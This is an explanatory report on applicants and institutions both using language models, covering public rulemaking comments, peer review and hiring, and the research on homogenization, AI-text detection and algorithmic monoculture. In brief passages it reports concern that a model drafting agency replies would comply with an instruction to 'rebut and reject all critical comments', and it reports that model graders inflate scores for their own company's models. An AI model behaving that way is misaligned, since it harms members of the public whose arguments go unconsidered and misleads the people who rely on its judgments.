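# When Applicants and Decision-Makers Both Use Language Models: Convergence, Lost Detail and Bias in Institutional Decisions

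## How submissions and reviews both came to pass through language models

Institutions make many of their decisions by reading. A university reads applications, a journal reads manuscripts, a funder reads proposals, and a government agency reads public comments on its draft rules. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write, summarise, sort and score such texts. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, both the people who write submissions and the people who read them have started using these models. In this report, a *petitioner* is anyone who submits text to an institution to get a decision, and a *decider* is the person or office that makes the decision. *Two-sided use* means that a model helped write the submission and a model also reads, summarises or scores it.

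Both submitters and reviewers took shortcuts before language models existed. Campaign groups have long given supporters form letters to sign, and agencies have long paid contractors to process the comments. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by category. Form letters are easy to recognise, and this sorting left commenters' words unchanged, whereas language models rewrite text.

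### One comment, from draft to reply

In the United States, an agency making a rule must usually publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to the significant ones, a procedure called notice and comment. Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes to let small foundries test the dust from their chimneys four times a year instead of every month. The rule and the resident in this example are invented, but the tools and the handling steps are real.

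The resident lives beside a foundry and opposes the change. Dust settles on her windowsills on Wednesday mornings, after the foundry runs a second furnace on Tuesday nights, and she has eleven months of dated photographs. The agency would want to know this, because four tests a year could miss every one of those nights.

She asks a chatbot for help, or she uses a dedicated tool such as the "AI Comment Drafter" on Federal Regulation Digest's *Comment Helper*, which turns a description of the user's concern into a comment. Wording, detail and emphasis can all change at this first step. If she types only that she is against the rule and worried about dust, the draft cannot mention the furnace. If she types the whole story, the model may still boil it down to "residents have observed elevated particulate levels". Her position can soften too. When Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*,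 asked models how real proposed rules should change, 85.9% of the claims from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini recommended modifying the proposal and 5.1% opposed it. The figures for human comments were 43.8% and 30.4%. (The question itself invites amendments, which may account for part of the gap.)

Using a model also helps her. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which people found comments easier to write with a model, and the comments received higher quality ratings whatever the writer's education. The writers didn't understand the policy any better, though, and someone in that position may well miss that the draft has shifted her argument. Her photographs may not restore what was lost, because EPA treats the written comment as the official one when a submission includes multimedia, and tells commenters that the text should discuss every point they wish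 to make.

According to the same guidance, a model at the agency may pick out the substantive comments, separate the arguments in them and sort those by theme. PNNL, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, calls the separating step "bracketing". Detail can disappear if bracketing leaves the furnace in one piece and the testing schedule in another, since neither piece makes the point alone. Sorting affects emphasis, and if the comment is filed under "health", it may never reach the engineer who knows about testing schedules. The filing may also depend on which model the agency bought. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), four models independently classified the same forty comments, and human annotators then saw the pooled labels, including any that only one model had produced.

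The next step is summarizing, which drops the original wording by design and may drop detail too. *AI and Public Comment* (Erickson, 2026) draws on 26 interviews about state and federal comment processing, and the staff concerns it reports include a loss of nuance and context. One interviewee avoids this by using the model as an index to find the relevant passage, then reading the letter. The difference matters a good deal, because someone who reads only the summary never sees the resident's own words.

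The last step is replying to comments, and EPA's guidance, last updated in October 2025, states that humans draft the responses. Yet the agency's 2025 inventory of AI uses lists a pilot in its Region 8 office that summarises comments and drafts responses, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). Either staff write the final responses from scratch, or the guidance does not yet reflect the pilot. A model's draft can set the emphasis of a reply before anyone has thought about it. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation contrasts the neutral instruction to "respond to each comment" with an instruction to "rebut and reject all critical comments". An employee given the second instruction might develop qualms while writing, but the post raises the concern that a model would simply comply.

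If every step goes badly, the resident receives a courteous paragraph about monitoring frequency, and nobody at the agency has heard about Tuesday nights.

### Why the evidence has to fill four cells

Blaming two-sided use for a bad outcome requires showing that the combination does something that neither side's use does by itself, since the chatbot alone or the agency's software alone might have done the damage. This means comparing four groups of cases: those where neither side used a model, only the applicant did, only the decision-maker did, or both did. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) provides an example from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where reviewers rate papers from 1 to 10. The table gives mean ratings for 2024 and 2025 combined. "With a model" means that a statistical detector put the model-written share of the text above 15%.

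| | Review without a model | Review with a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Paper without a model** | Neither side: 5.12 | Decider only: 5.37 |
| **Paper with a model** | Petitioner only: 4.15 | Both sides: 4.78 |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would notice that model-assisted reviewers gave model-assisted papers 0.63 points more than other reviewers did, and might suspect favouritism. The top row shows that they were also 0.25 points kinder to everyone else. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would reach the opposite conclusion, that model-assisted reviewers dislike model-assisted papers. With all four cells one can subtract the general kindness from the special kindness:

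(4.78 − 4.15) − (5.37 − 5.12) = 0.63 − 0.25 = 0.38

Statisticians call this difference between differences an interaction. A claim about two-sided use is a claim that the interaction is not zero.

Comparing all four combinations of papers and reviews, with and without model assistance, is necessary but not sufficient, because the combinations contain different sets of papers. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared the reviews of each of the 10,945 papers that had received at least one review of each type. Model-assisted reviewers' extra leniency towards model-assisted papers shrank to 0.096 points, weak evidence of any effect. Most of the apparent favouritism arose because model-assisted reviewers were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and model-assisted papers were more often weak.

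An experimenter can avoid this trouble by holding the petitioner fixed. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. This design allows a clean comparison between writer models (the models that draft submissions). But because models produced all the letters and scores, the study covers the bottom-right cell in depth and has no data for the other three.

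The record of two-sided use differs by setting:

- **Peer review:** Sharma and colleagues detected model text both in papers and in the reviews of those same papers, so here one can observe the two sides together.
- **Hiring:** Pagan and colleagues cite surveys in which most job seekers report using AI tools for their applications, and note that employers increasingly screen with language models.
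- **Rulemaking:** Spangher and colleagues describe models that help citizens draft comments and count at least seven federal agencies with AI tools for comment analysis, which leaves open how often a single comment meets a model at both ends.
- **Grants:** Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had ChatGPT judge, in under 120 characters each, whether humanities grants counted as diversity programmes, as Government Executive reports, but this documents the decider's side alone.
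- **Complaints:** A complaint passes through the same drafting, sorting and reply as a comment on a rule, so a model could enter at either end, but finding one at one end does not establish one at the other.

### Convergence, loss and preference are separate problems

People who worry about this arrangement tend to treat three possible effects as one: petitioners' arguments become more alike, detail gets lost before it reaches the decider, and decisions come to favour whatever models pick out or rate highly. Any of these can happen without the others, as the foundry rule illustrates.

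Suppose forty residents dislike the rule but have no particular argument against it. Each asks a chatbot for one, and all forty send letters arguing that late detection raises clean-up costs. A civil servant reads every letter in full and weighs them fairly. The arguments have converged, but no facts the residents supplied have been lost and no model has influenced the ruling.

If the forty people instead wrote by hand, each with a different argument, the agency's model could accurately summarize each submission in one line but omit the dates, addresses and measurements. The arguments would stay as varied as they were in the submissions, and the model would rank nobody above anybody else, but the decision-maker would no longer have the evidence.

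In the third case, the agency keeps every letter whole and uses a model to rank which ones deserve attention first. The model puts letters that cite section numbers above letters that report the same fault from experience. The letters remain different from one another, and the ranking changes only their chances of getting attention.

The general term for convergence is *homogenization*, a fall in the variety of texts, arguments or decisions compared with what people produced without models. Style can be uniform while content varies. Pagan and colleagues' eleven writer models all produced dense, formal letters, with readability between 6 and 21 on a scale where 100 is easiest, but the letters responded to the particular job and candidate. This shows uniform style but not a fall in variety, because there were no letters by human writers to compare. Spangher and colleagues found a related gap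 in rulemaking, where 65–82% of the argumentative frames and style markers in model-written comments matched some human comment on the same rule, but only 18–30% of the claims did.

Decisions can converge even when the submissions differ. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, review papers by itself, and it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. This kind of convergence may matter most to a petitioner, and comparing the submitted texts would not reveal it.

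### How researchers measure likeness, difference and model use

**Embedding similarity.** A model can represent a text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how similar two lists are is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths when they are treated as arrows.

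cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. The first is how formal a letter is, and the second is how strongly it opposes the rule. One formal letter against the rule might be (4, 3) and another (3, 4). Both arrows have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96.

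Comparing the first letter with two more shows the weakness of this measure. A formal letter in *favour* of the rule is (4, −3), and its similarity to the first letter is (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28. A chatty letter *against* the rule is (−4, 3), and its similarity is −0.28. The first letter therefore scores as closer to the formal letter with the opposite position than to the chatty letter with the same position. Actual embeddings do not keep style and content in separate entries, so the two are harder to separate. If a chatbot polishes everyone's grammar, average similarity can rise even though nobody's argument has changed.

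The similarity score also needs a baseline. In Pagan and colleagues' data, letters for the same job scored 0.68–0.78, while letters for different jobs scored 0.46–0.54. A score of 0.7 might therefore mean only that two people applied for the same job. To show homogenization, a study has to compare texts on the same subject written with and without models.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often report **Cohen's d**, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups (the pooled standard deviation). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the bottom row of the ICLR table, the averages differ by 0.63 and ratings in both cells have a standard deviation of about 1.9, so d is roughly 0.34. The top row gives about 0.15. Even with a "large" effect, the groups overlap considerably. At d = 0.8, with bell-shaped scores of equal spread,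 a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower one about 71% of the time.

Because d divides the difference in scores by their spread, it can mislead when one evaluator bunches its scores. A half-point difference gives d = 0.25 when the standard deviation is 2, but d = 1 when it is 0.5. Models that score submissions do sometimes bunch their scores, as GPT-4o did. The number of outcomes that changed also depends on how many cases were near the cut-off, which d does not measure.

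Estimating how much of a collection came from models is far easier than judging a single document. Sharma and colleagues use a method that treats a text as a mixture of typical human and typical model vocabulary, and finds the model share that best fits the words observed. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 10% of model-written sentences and 1% of human-written ones. If it appears in 280 of a collection's 10,000 sentences, or 2.8%, the model share α solves 2.8 = 10α + 1(1 − α), which gives α = 0.2, or 20%.

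For a single comment of twenty sentences, the same calculation gives a best estimate of zero if the phrase is absent and 44% if it occurs once, in 5% of the sentences. Real methods use the whole vocabulary, so their estimates are more stable, but short texts still give them little data.

False alarms are another reason to trust estimated totals over verdicts on individual texts. Pew Research Center found that a detector flagged about 1% of sampled .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so presumably most of those flags were wrong. If models wrote 200 of 10,000 comments, a detector that caught all 200 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 298 comments, about a third of them written by people. An analyst who knows the error rate can correct the total, but can't tell from it which comments were wrongly flagged.

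In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran over 3,000 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, to measure AI use in aggregate. Pangram's maker partly funded the study. Scores were near zero in 2021, and by 2026 four of the ten sources showed a significant signal. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that paraphrase and deliberate evasion can defeat detectors, and they advise against confident claims about single documents.

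Edited and mixed texts are the hardest for detectors to classify. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from staff prompts and data, reports results from the detector Pangram on 144 comments in two Federal Communications Commission proceedings. Pangram rated 91% of the comments fully human. For one satellite company's filing, a single label of "human" or "AI" would be wrong. Its first seven passages each scored 4% or less for AI writing and a later one scored 79%, which suggests that lawyers wrote the core and a model helped with the routine parts.

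A petitioner can also take an argument entirely from a chatbot and put it in her own words, and the detector will find nothing. Detectors miss even more of the use by decision-makers, because a model can sort or summarise the comments without any of its wording appearing in the final rule.

### Why models tend towards typical answers

A language model is first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, so common ways of continuing a document become likely and rare ones unlikely. Suppose 60% of the comments on air-quality rules in its training text argued from cost, 30% from health and 10% from personal experience. A model that reproduced those shares would produce the cost argument for most people who asked. Many systems also favour the likelier options when they generate text. If the effect is to square each share and rescale the results to total 100%, cost rises to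 78%, while health falls to 20% and personal experience to 2%.

Developers then have people compare the model's answers, and train it towards the ones they prefer. An answer that most raters find sensible will usually beat one that a few find excellent and the rest find odd. Since companies train on overlapping text and tune in similar ways, their models can end up with similar habits. This mechanism is plausible, but it does not show how much each stage contributes.

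Spangher and colleagues propose a further cause, specific to rulemaking. A proposed rule is full of section numbers, defined terms and legal formulas, so including it in the prompt may lead the model to write like the lawyers and officials who draft such documents. Their results are consistent with this explanation, though they did not test it directly. Procedural claims made up 60.3% of GPT-5 mini's claims and 15.7% of human claims, while arguments from experience made up 0.8% and 5.8%. Telling GPT-5 to write as particular stakeholders raised the share of its claims that some human had also made from 18.1% to only 20.3%, while giving it facts from other human comments raised the share to 24.7%. The resident beside the foundry can likewise give the model the details about the furnace, the dates and the Tuesday nights, and then check that they are still in the draft.

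## What mathematical models predict when deciders share an evaluator

Many institutions buy their screening software from the same few companies. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that in May 2023 one vendor, HireVue, supplied hiring algorithms to more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and to eight of the ten largest US federal agencies. Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for cases where many deciders rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop.

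Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a group of deciders can make worse decisions overall when they share an algorithm, even if it works as intended and is more accurate than each person it replaces. Their model and most of those that followed describe hiring, so applying them to government offices requires care.

### Two firms and one ranking

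In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm can see that value, so each relies on a ranking that contains errors. A firm can use either its own human evaluator, whose errors are unrelated to those of the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

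An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. One candidate is good and two are equally bad. The algorithm ranks the good one first, second or third with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. For each human evaluator, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

Suppose both firms use humans. The firm that hires first gets the good candidate half the time. Otherwise it takes one of the bad ones, and the second firm's evaluator has two people left to choose from. She picks the good candidate if she ranked him first (0.5), or if she ranked him second behind the person who has just gone (0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125), which makes 0.625 in all. The chance that one of the firms hires the good candidate is therefore

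0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.8125

If both firms buy the algorithm, they work down a single list and hire the top two names on it. The chance that the good candidate is one of them is

0.6 + 0.2 = 0.80

The better ranking gives the worse result because the second firm is less likely to find the good candidate after the first firm misses him. When one human misses him, a second, independent evaluator finds him 62.5% of the time. When the algorithm misses him, the second firm uses the same faulty list, and he is next on it only 50% of the time (0.2 / 0.4).

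Each firm still has good reason to buy the algorithm. Suppose one firm uses it and its rival uses a human. The firm with the algorithm gets the good candidate with probability 0.6 if it hires first. If it hires second, it can get him only if the human missed him (probability 0.5). The algorithm then picks him with probability 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the firm's chance is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Its average over the two orders is 0.475. The firm with the human has a chance of 0.5 going first and 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25 going second, an average of 0.375. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

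| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses a human** | 0.406 | 0.375 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 0.475 | 0.400 |

Each firm does better by buying the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each ends up with 0.400, when it could have had 0.406 if neither had bought it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow everybody's journey. In the example, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other a human, which finds the good candidate 85% of the time, but the firm with the human would want to switch.

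Both firms buy the algorithm and end up worse off only when it is slightly better than people. If the human figures stay the same and the algorithm's remaining probability is split equally between second and third place, this happens when its chance of ranking the good candidate first is between about 0.556 and 0.625. Below that range, a firm whose rival has the algorithm does better with its own human evaluator. Above it, two firms sharing the algorithm do better than two firms using humans.

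Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, a firm hiring second must do better with an independent ranking than by copying the first firm's equally accurate one. Second, it must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. The example meets both conditions. A firm that hires second with its own human gets the good candidate 31.25% of the time when the first firm also uses a human. This falls to 25% if the second firm copies the first firm's list, or if the first firm uses the algorithm instead of a human.

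The proof starts with an algorithm no better than a human and gradually improves it. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers to use a human. Once the algorithm is good enough, the firm prefers to use it too. At some point in between, the firm does equally well with either. But a firm using a human does better when its rival also uses one, so at that point two firms sharing the algorithm are worse off than two firms using humans. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, a firm whose rival uses it strictly prefers to use it too, but both firms are still worse off than if they both used humans.

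Whether the conditions hold depends on how errors arise. They always hold under the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place by a new random draw from the remaining candidates, the second name on a shared list is as good a choice as a new evaluation would produce, so sharing does no harm. Which model better describes a language model scoring cover letters can't be settled by theory alone.

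The losses that Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly modest. Sharing an evaluator lowered the total quality of hires by about 4% in one case with three candidates, and with three firms and four candidates it lowered each firm's average from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when each firm chooses its ranking selfishly, the best achievable total is at most twice what the firms reach, however many firms and algorithms there are.

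Their argument divides the people hired in the best arrangement into two groups. Earlier firms have already hired some of them in the selfish arrangement, so the selfish total includes their value. The rest are still available, and a firm that switched its method could do at least as well as hiring them. Since no firm wants to switch, the selfish total must also be at least as large as the value of this second group. One of the two groups holds at least half the value of the best arrangement, so the selfish total is at least half the best total. In the example above, the ratio of the best total to the selfish total is only 0.85 / 0.80, or about 1.06.

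The ceiling on the loss depends on the assumption that every ranking source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A systematically biased source can violate that assumption, and the possible loss grows without limit as the violation gets larger.

### The same people turned away everywhere

Kleinberg and Raghavan measured the quality of the people firms hired. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looked at the people firms rejected. It introduced the term *outcome homogenization* for cases in which particular people or groups get a negative outcome from every decider they deal with.

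Suppose 10,000 people apply to four offices. All of them deserve a yes, and each office wrongly rejects 20%. If the offices err independently, the chance that all four reject the same person is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

or 0.16%, which is 16 people. If the four offices share one system that always gives the same answer, they all reject the same 20%, which is 2,000 people. The offices make 8,000 mistakes in either case. With independent errors, 5,904 people suffer at least one wrongful rejection, but nearly all of them succeed somewhere else. With a shared system 8,000 people suffer none and 2,000 have nowhere left to go. An auditor who examined one office at a time would find a 20% error rate in both worlds and see no difference.

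To detect the difference, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues divide the observed share of applicants rejected everywhere by the share that independent errors would produce. A result of 1 means the errors look independent, and the shared system in the example scores 0.20 / 0.0016 = 125. In their tests on three datasets from fairness research, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how developers adapted the model. Two offices whose software uses the same foundation model may therefore be less alike than the shared model suggests.

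The 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues covers real hiring records for 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all of them with algorithms that score how people play online games, so no submitted text or language model was involved. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the rejections had been independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would have left about 3% without one. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got none, which is also more than independent rejections would produce.

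Some of that excess could have ordinary causes. The vendor stores each applicant's game results for up to 330 days and reuses them, so one poor result counts against every application in that period. Applicants also differ in ability, and even unconnected employers would tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues defend independence as a baseline by citing a study in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms and the rejections appeared independent. But Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for all the firms to reject. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences between applicants.

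The same study shows that a shared vendor does not necessarily shut an applicant out everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 applicants with each of 495 models, and even the least successful applicant passed 52. Applicants would need to submit about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

### When the number of places is fixed

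The four offices in the example can accept as many people as they like, but universities and employers usually can't, and this changes the result. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models many firms competing for applicants who have their own preferences among firms. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus random error. Under monoculture all firms see the same error, and under *polyculture* each firm's error is independent. Every firm makes offers to applicants who score above a cut-off, and applicants take the offer they like best.

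With 1,000 applicants and 500 places, 500 people miss out whether firms use different evaluators (polyculture) or share one (monoculture). Under polyculture, each applicant gets many scores and needs to get lucky on only one, so firms must set a high cut-off to avoid hiring too many people. Under monoculture, each applicant gets a single score, and firms lower the cut-off until the places are full.

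Sharing an evaluator changes which applicants miss out. When many firms evaluate independently and very large errors are rare, an applicant's highest score becomes a reliable guide to true value, and almost all the places go to the strongest applicants. With a shared evaluator, one unlucky score can shut a strong applicant out of every firm, and adding more firms doesn't help.

Peng and Garg also find benefits for applicants. Anyone who clears the shared cut-off clears it everywhere, so everyone who gets a place gets their first choice. Sending more applications also brings no advantage, which matters because applying costs money. Among US college applicants in 2021–22, those who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Some strong applicants are still worse off, because their better chance of getting their first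 choice comes with a higher risk of getting no place at all.

The effect of a shared evaluator depends heavily on whether places are limited. A university or a grant fund resembles Peng and Garg's market, where a shared evaluator changes who is selected but not how many. An office that upholds every valid complaint has no quota, and neither does an agency deciding which comments raise a significant point. Without places to fill, they don't lower the bar to compensate for a shared mistake, so the four-office arithmetic applies.

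### How alike real models are

Deciders who buy from different suppliers might avoid these problems if the suppliers' models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong, because two good models often agree simply by being right.

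On the Hugging Face questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if their errors were random. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An office that switches to another supplier's best model may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

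Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared a sample of these with ratings of their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because any quirk in a human rating affects both gaps.

They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly assigned language model instead, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model and one job description, the figure would be 75%, since every firm would interview the same quarter. Using different models therefore leaves far fewer people without an interview than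 using one model, but many more than random selection would. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job.

In a second simulation, with 60 applicants and 30 single vacancies, applicants got their most preferred matches when all firms shared one model, as Peng and Garg predicted. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job in that market, and raised it about sevenfold when firms chose at random. For the firms, sharing a single randomly chosen model was the worst of the language-model arrangements. The most varied mix wasn't the best, however. Firms hired more of the people whom humans rated highly when they used each company's latest model, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. (The latest models then included GPT-4o mini and an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet, both long since superseded.)

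### How much agreement is too much

Kim and colleagues' baseline assumes that a model which gets a question wrong is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. Real exam questions often contain a trap. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of those who err and the others attract 15% each. Two models with nothing in common would then choose the same wrong answer

0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535

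or 53.5% of the time, well above the supposed chance rate of 33%.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both sets of questions with a baseline that allows for this. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. Here the test-takers are models, and each answer option counts as an item. On HELM, the excess agreement shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs of models. On the Hugging Face data, some of it remained.

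This doesn't establish that the HELM models are independent. The method estimates how hard an item is from the models' own answers, so if every model shares a weakness, the items affected by it look difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated, and the similarity appeared only when they added other companies' models. HELM's models may likewise be too similar to one another for the method to detect it, a possibility Jo and colleagues leave open. The Hugging Face models clustered by developer, which is better evidence of real monoculture.

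A sufficiently flexible baseline can provably explain away any pattern of agreement. An analyst therefore has to use something other than the data to decide which similarities to treat as expected, and should check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

If every model misreads an unusual employment history, the applicant loses everywhere, whether the cause is monoculture or a hard case. The distinction matters more to a decider who wants to fix the problem, because changing suppliers only helps if another model would read the history correctly.

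### The case for a shared evaluator

The fullest defence of monoculture is *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), written by a philosopher and one of the researchers who first modelled monoculture's dangers. Hedden and Raghavan argue that the common objections either fail or are not decisive. They consider hiring done entirely by algorithms, reasoning that if this extreme form is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

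On exclusion, Hedden and Raghavan start from the fact that the number of jobs is fixed. Once the top candidate takes a job, the runner-up moves to the top of the shared list, so rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by all. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of both Bommasani papers, stresses that people rejected by a shared screen never get human consideration, and she wants firms to randomise some decisions. Hedden and Raghavan answer that human consideration is usually worth little unless it changes who gets the job. That answer fits hiring better than public comment, where people write in large part to get the agency to consider an argument.

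Critics also fear that monoculture will shut out whole social groups, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to all be biased against it. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can miss out under polyculture even if no algorithm ranks them near the bottom. For example, someone who ranks second on every list gets no job if each firm has one opening and a different top candidate. Monoculture can make the exclusion of a group more likely, less likely or equally likely, depending on the assumptions about the algorithms.

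They add that bias may be easier to find when outcomes depend on a single ranking. The pymetrics records suggest that this depends on whether anyone checks positions individually. Selection rates pooled across all positions passed the usual US test for adverse impact, but about 11% of individual positions failed it for Black applicants.

Another version of the objection is that a single fixed algorithm gives each candidate a chance of either 0 or 1, whereas fairness might require chances in proportion to merit. Hedden and Raghavan reply that extreme chances can still be closer to the fair ones than even chances are. For example, if two candidates' merits call for chances of 0.9 and 0.1, then 1 and 0 are closer than 0.5 each.

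Polyculture also does not guarantee that jobs rotate over time. Suppose one firm ranks three people A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B is out of work again.

Some people worry that a shared evaluator takes away the chance to learn from one rejection and do better at the next firm. Hedden and Raghavan think this applies only to a crude algorithm that ignores anything a candidate can change. They also note that the freedom to keep trying favours people with the money and time to use it.

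They take the loss of information more seriously, and accept that several independent evaluators will usually beat one of the same quality. In practice, human evaluators share biases and algorithms share training data, so the evaluators in a real polyculture are less independent than the models assume. Firms also have an incentive to look for information their rivals lack. A single system could instead average the scores of many different evaluators. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined system made the best hires, followed closely by polyculture and less closely by an ordinary shared algorithm. But somebody has to keep producing the separate judgements, and firms may have bought an algorithm to avoid that work.

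Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that a shared system may stop exploring. If the first few recruiters pass over a candidate, a platform that always shows the apparent best may never show that person again, whereas separate systems each have a chance to discover the mistake. They prove that when everyone picks what looks best at the time, separate systems identify the better of two options more often than a shared one over a long enough period. But they also observe that large platforms already experiment on purpose, and that firms competing for one top candidate have to try others.

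Their defence is strongest where opportunities are limited and nobody can take more than one. They acknowledge that a shared ranking would exclude more people where every decider can choose the same winner, as with film awards. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Like decisions in those fields, many decisions by government offices involve no competition for places.

### What the models hold fixed

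Firms that share a ranking can still choose to interview different applicants. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) study firms that all see the same score for each applicant, which is the probability of passing an interview. Suppose two firms can interview one person each, the top two applicants score 0.9 and 0.8, and both firms would reach the same verdict on any applicant. If both interview the top applicant, each has a 0.45 chance of making a hire, but a firm that switches to the second applicant has a 0.8 chance.

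Strategic firms therefore spread out their interviews. One might interview the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants and skip the second to avoid competition. When many firms each have few interviews, the result is close to the best possible. But a firm can do this only if it knows how many rivals are pursuing each applicant. Baek and colleagues show that a firm learns this very slowly from its own hiring records, so the shared platform would have to publish it.

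Firms could also screen applicants on different documents. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a numerical example with two firms, each using an AI screener that focuses on either CVs or letters. High-productivity applicants make up 73% of each firm's workforce if the screeners focus on different documents, and 69% if they focus on the same type.

All this adaptation happens on the deciders' side. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, as in those of Peng and Garg and of Baek and colleagues, an applicant's score doesn't depend on how the applicant writes. That assumption weakens when applicants use language models too. The algorithm in the two-firm example ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, a rate the model holds fixed. If all three candidates have a chatbot rewrite their letters until the algorithm can't tell them apart, the good one is equally likely to be anywhere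 on the list, and two firms sharing the algorithm find him 67% of the time instead of 80%. A chatbot that helped him describe real achievements more clearly could raise the figure.

Hedden and Raghavan discuss an earlier model, also by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which candidates do respond. They can improve their real quality, which raises their score a little on every measure, or game one measure, which raises their score a lot on that measure alone. Gaming works best when everyone uses the same measure. Under polyculture, a candidate can still pick one firm and game its algorithm. Averaging many measures into one shared score might discourage gaming more than either polyculture or a single shared measure.

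In a test close to two-sided use, Kim and colleagues had some models grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, and gave especially inflated scores to some models from their own company, because a grader that makes the same mistake marks it as correct. The study did not measure what happens when models help write résumés.

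Many petitioners also face only one decider. Only the EPA can consider the comment from the resident beside the foundry, so it makes no difference to her whether other agencies use the same software. But she can be harmed if staff within the EPA rely on the same model. Twenty civil servants reading by hand would make somewhat different mistakes, and one might catch what another missed. If an office uses one model to summarise a complaint when it arrives and again on appeal, the appeal is likely to repeat the original error, much as the four offices repeat one another's errors when they share a system.

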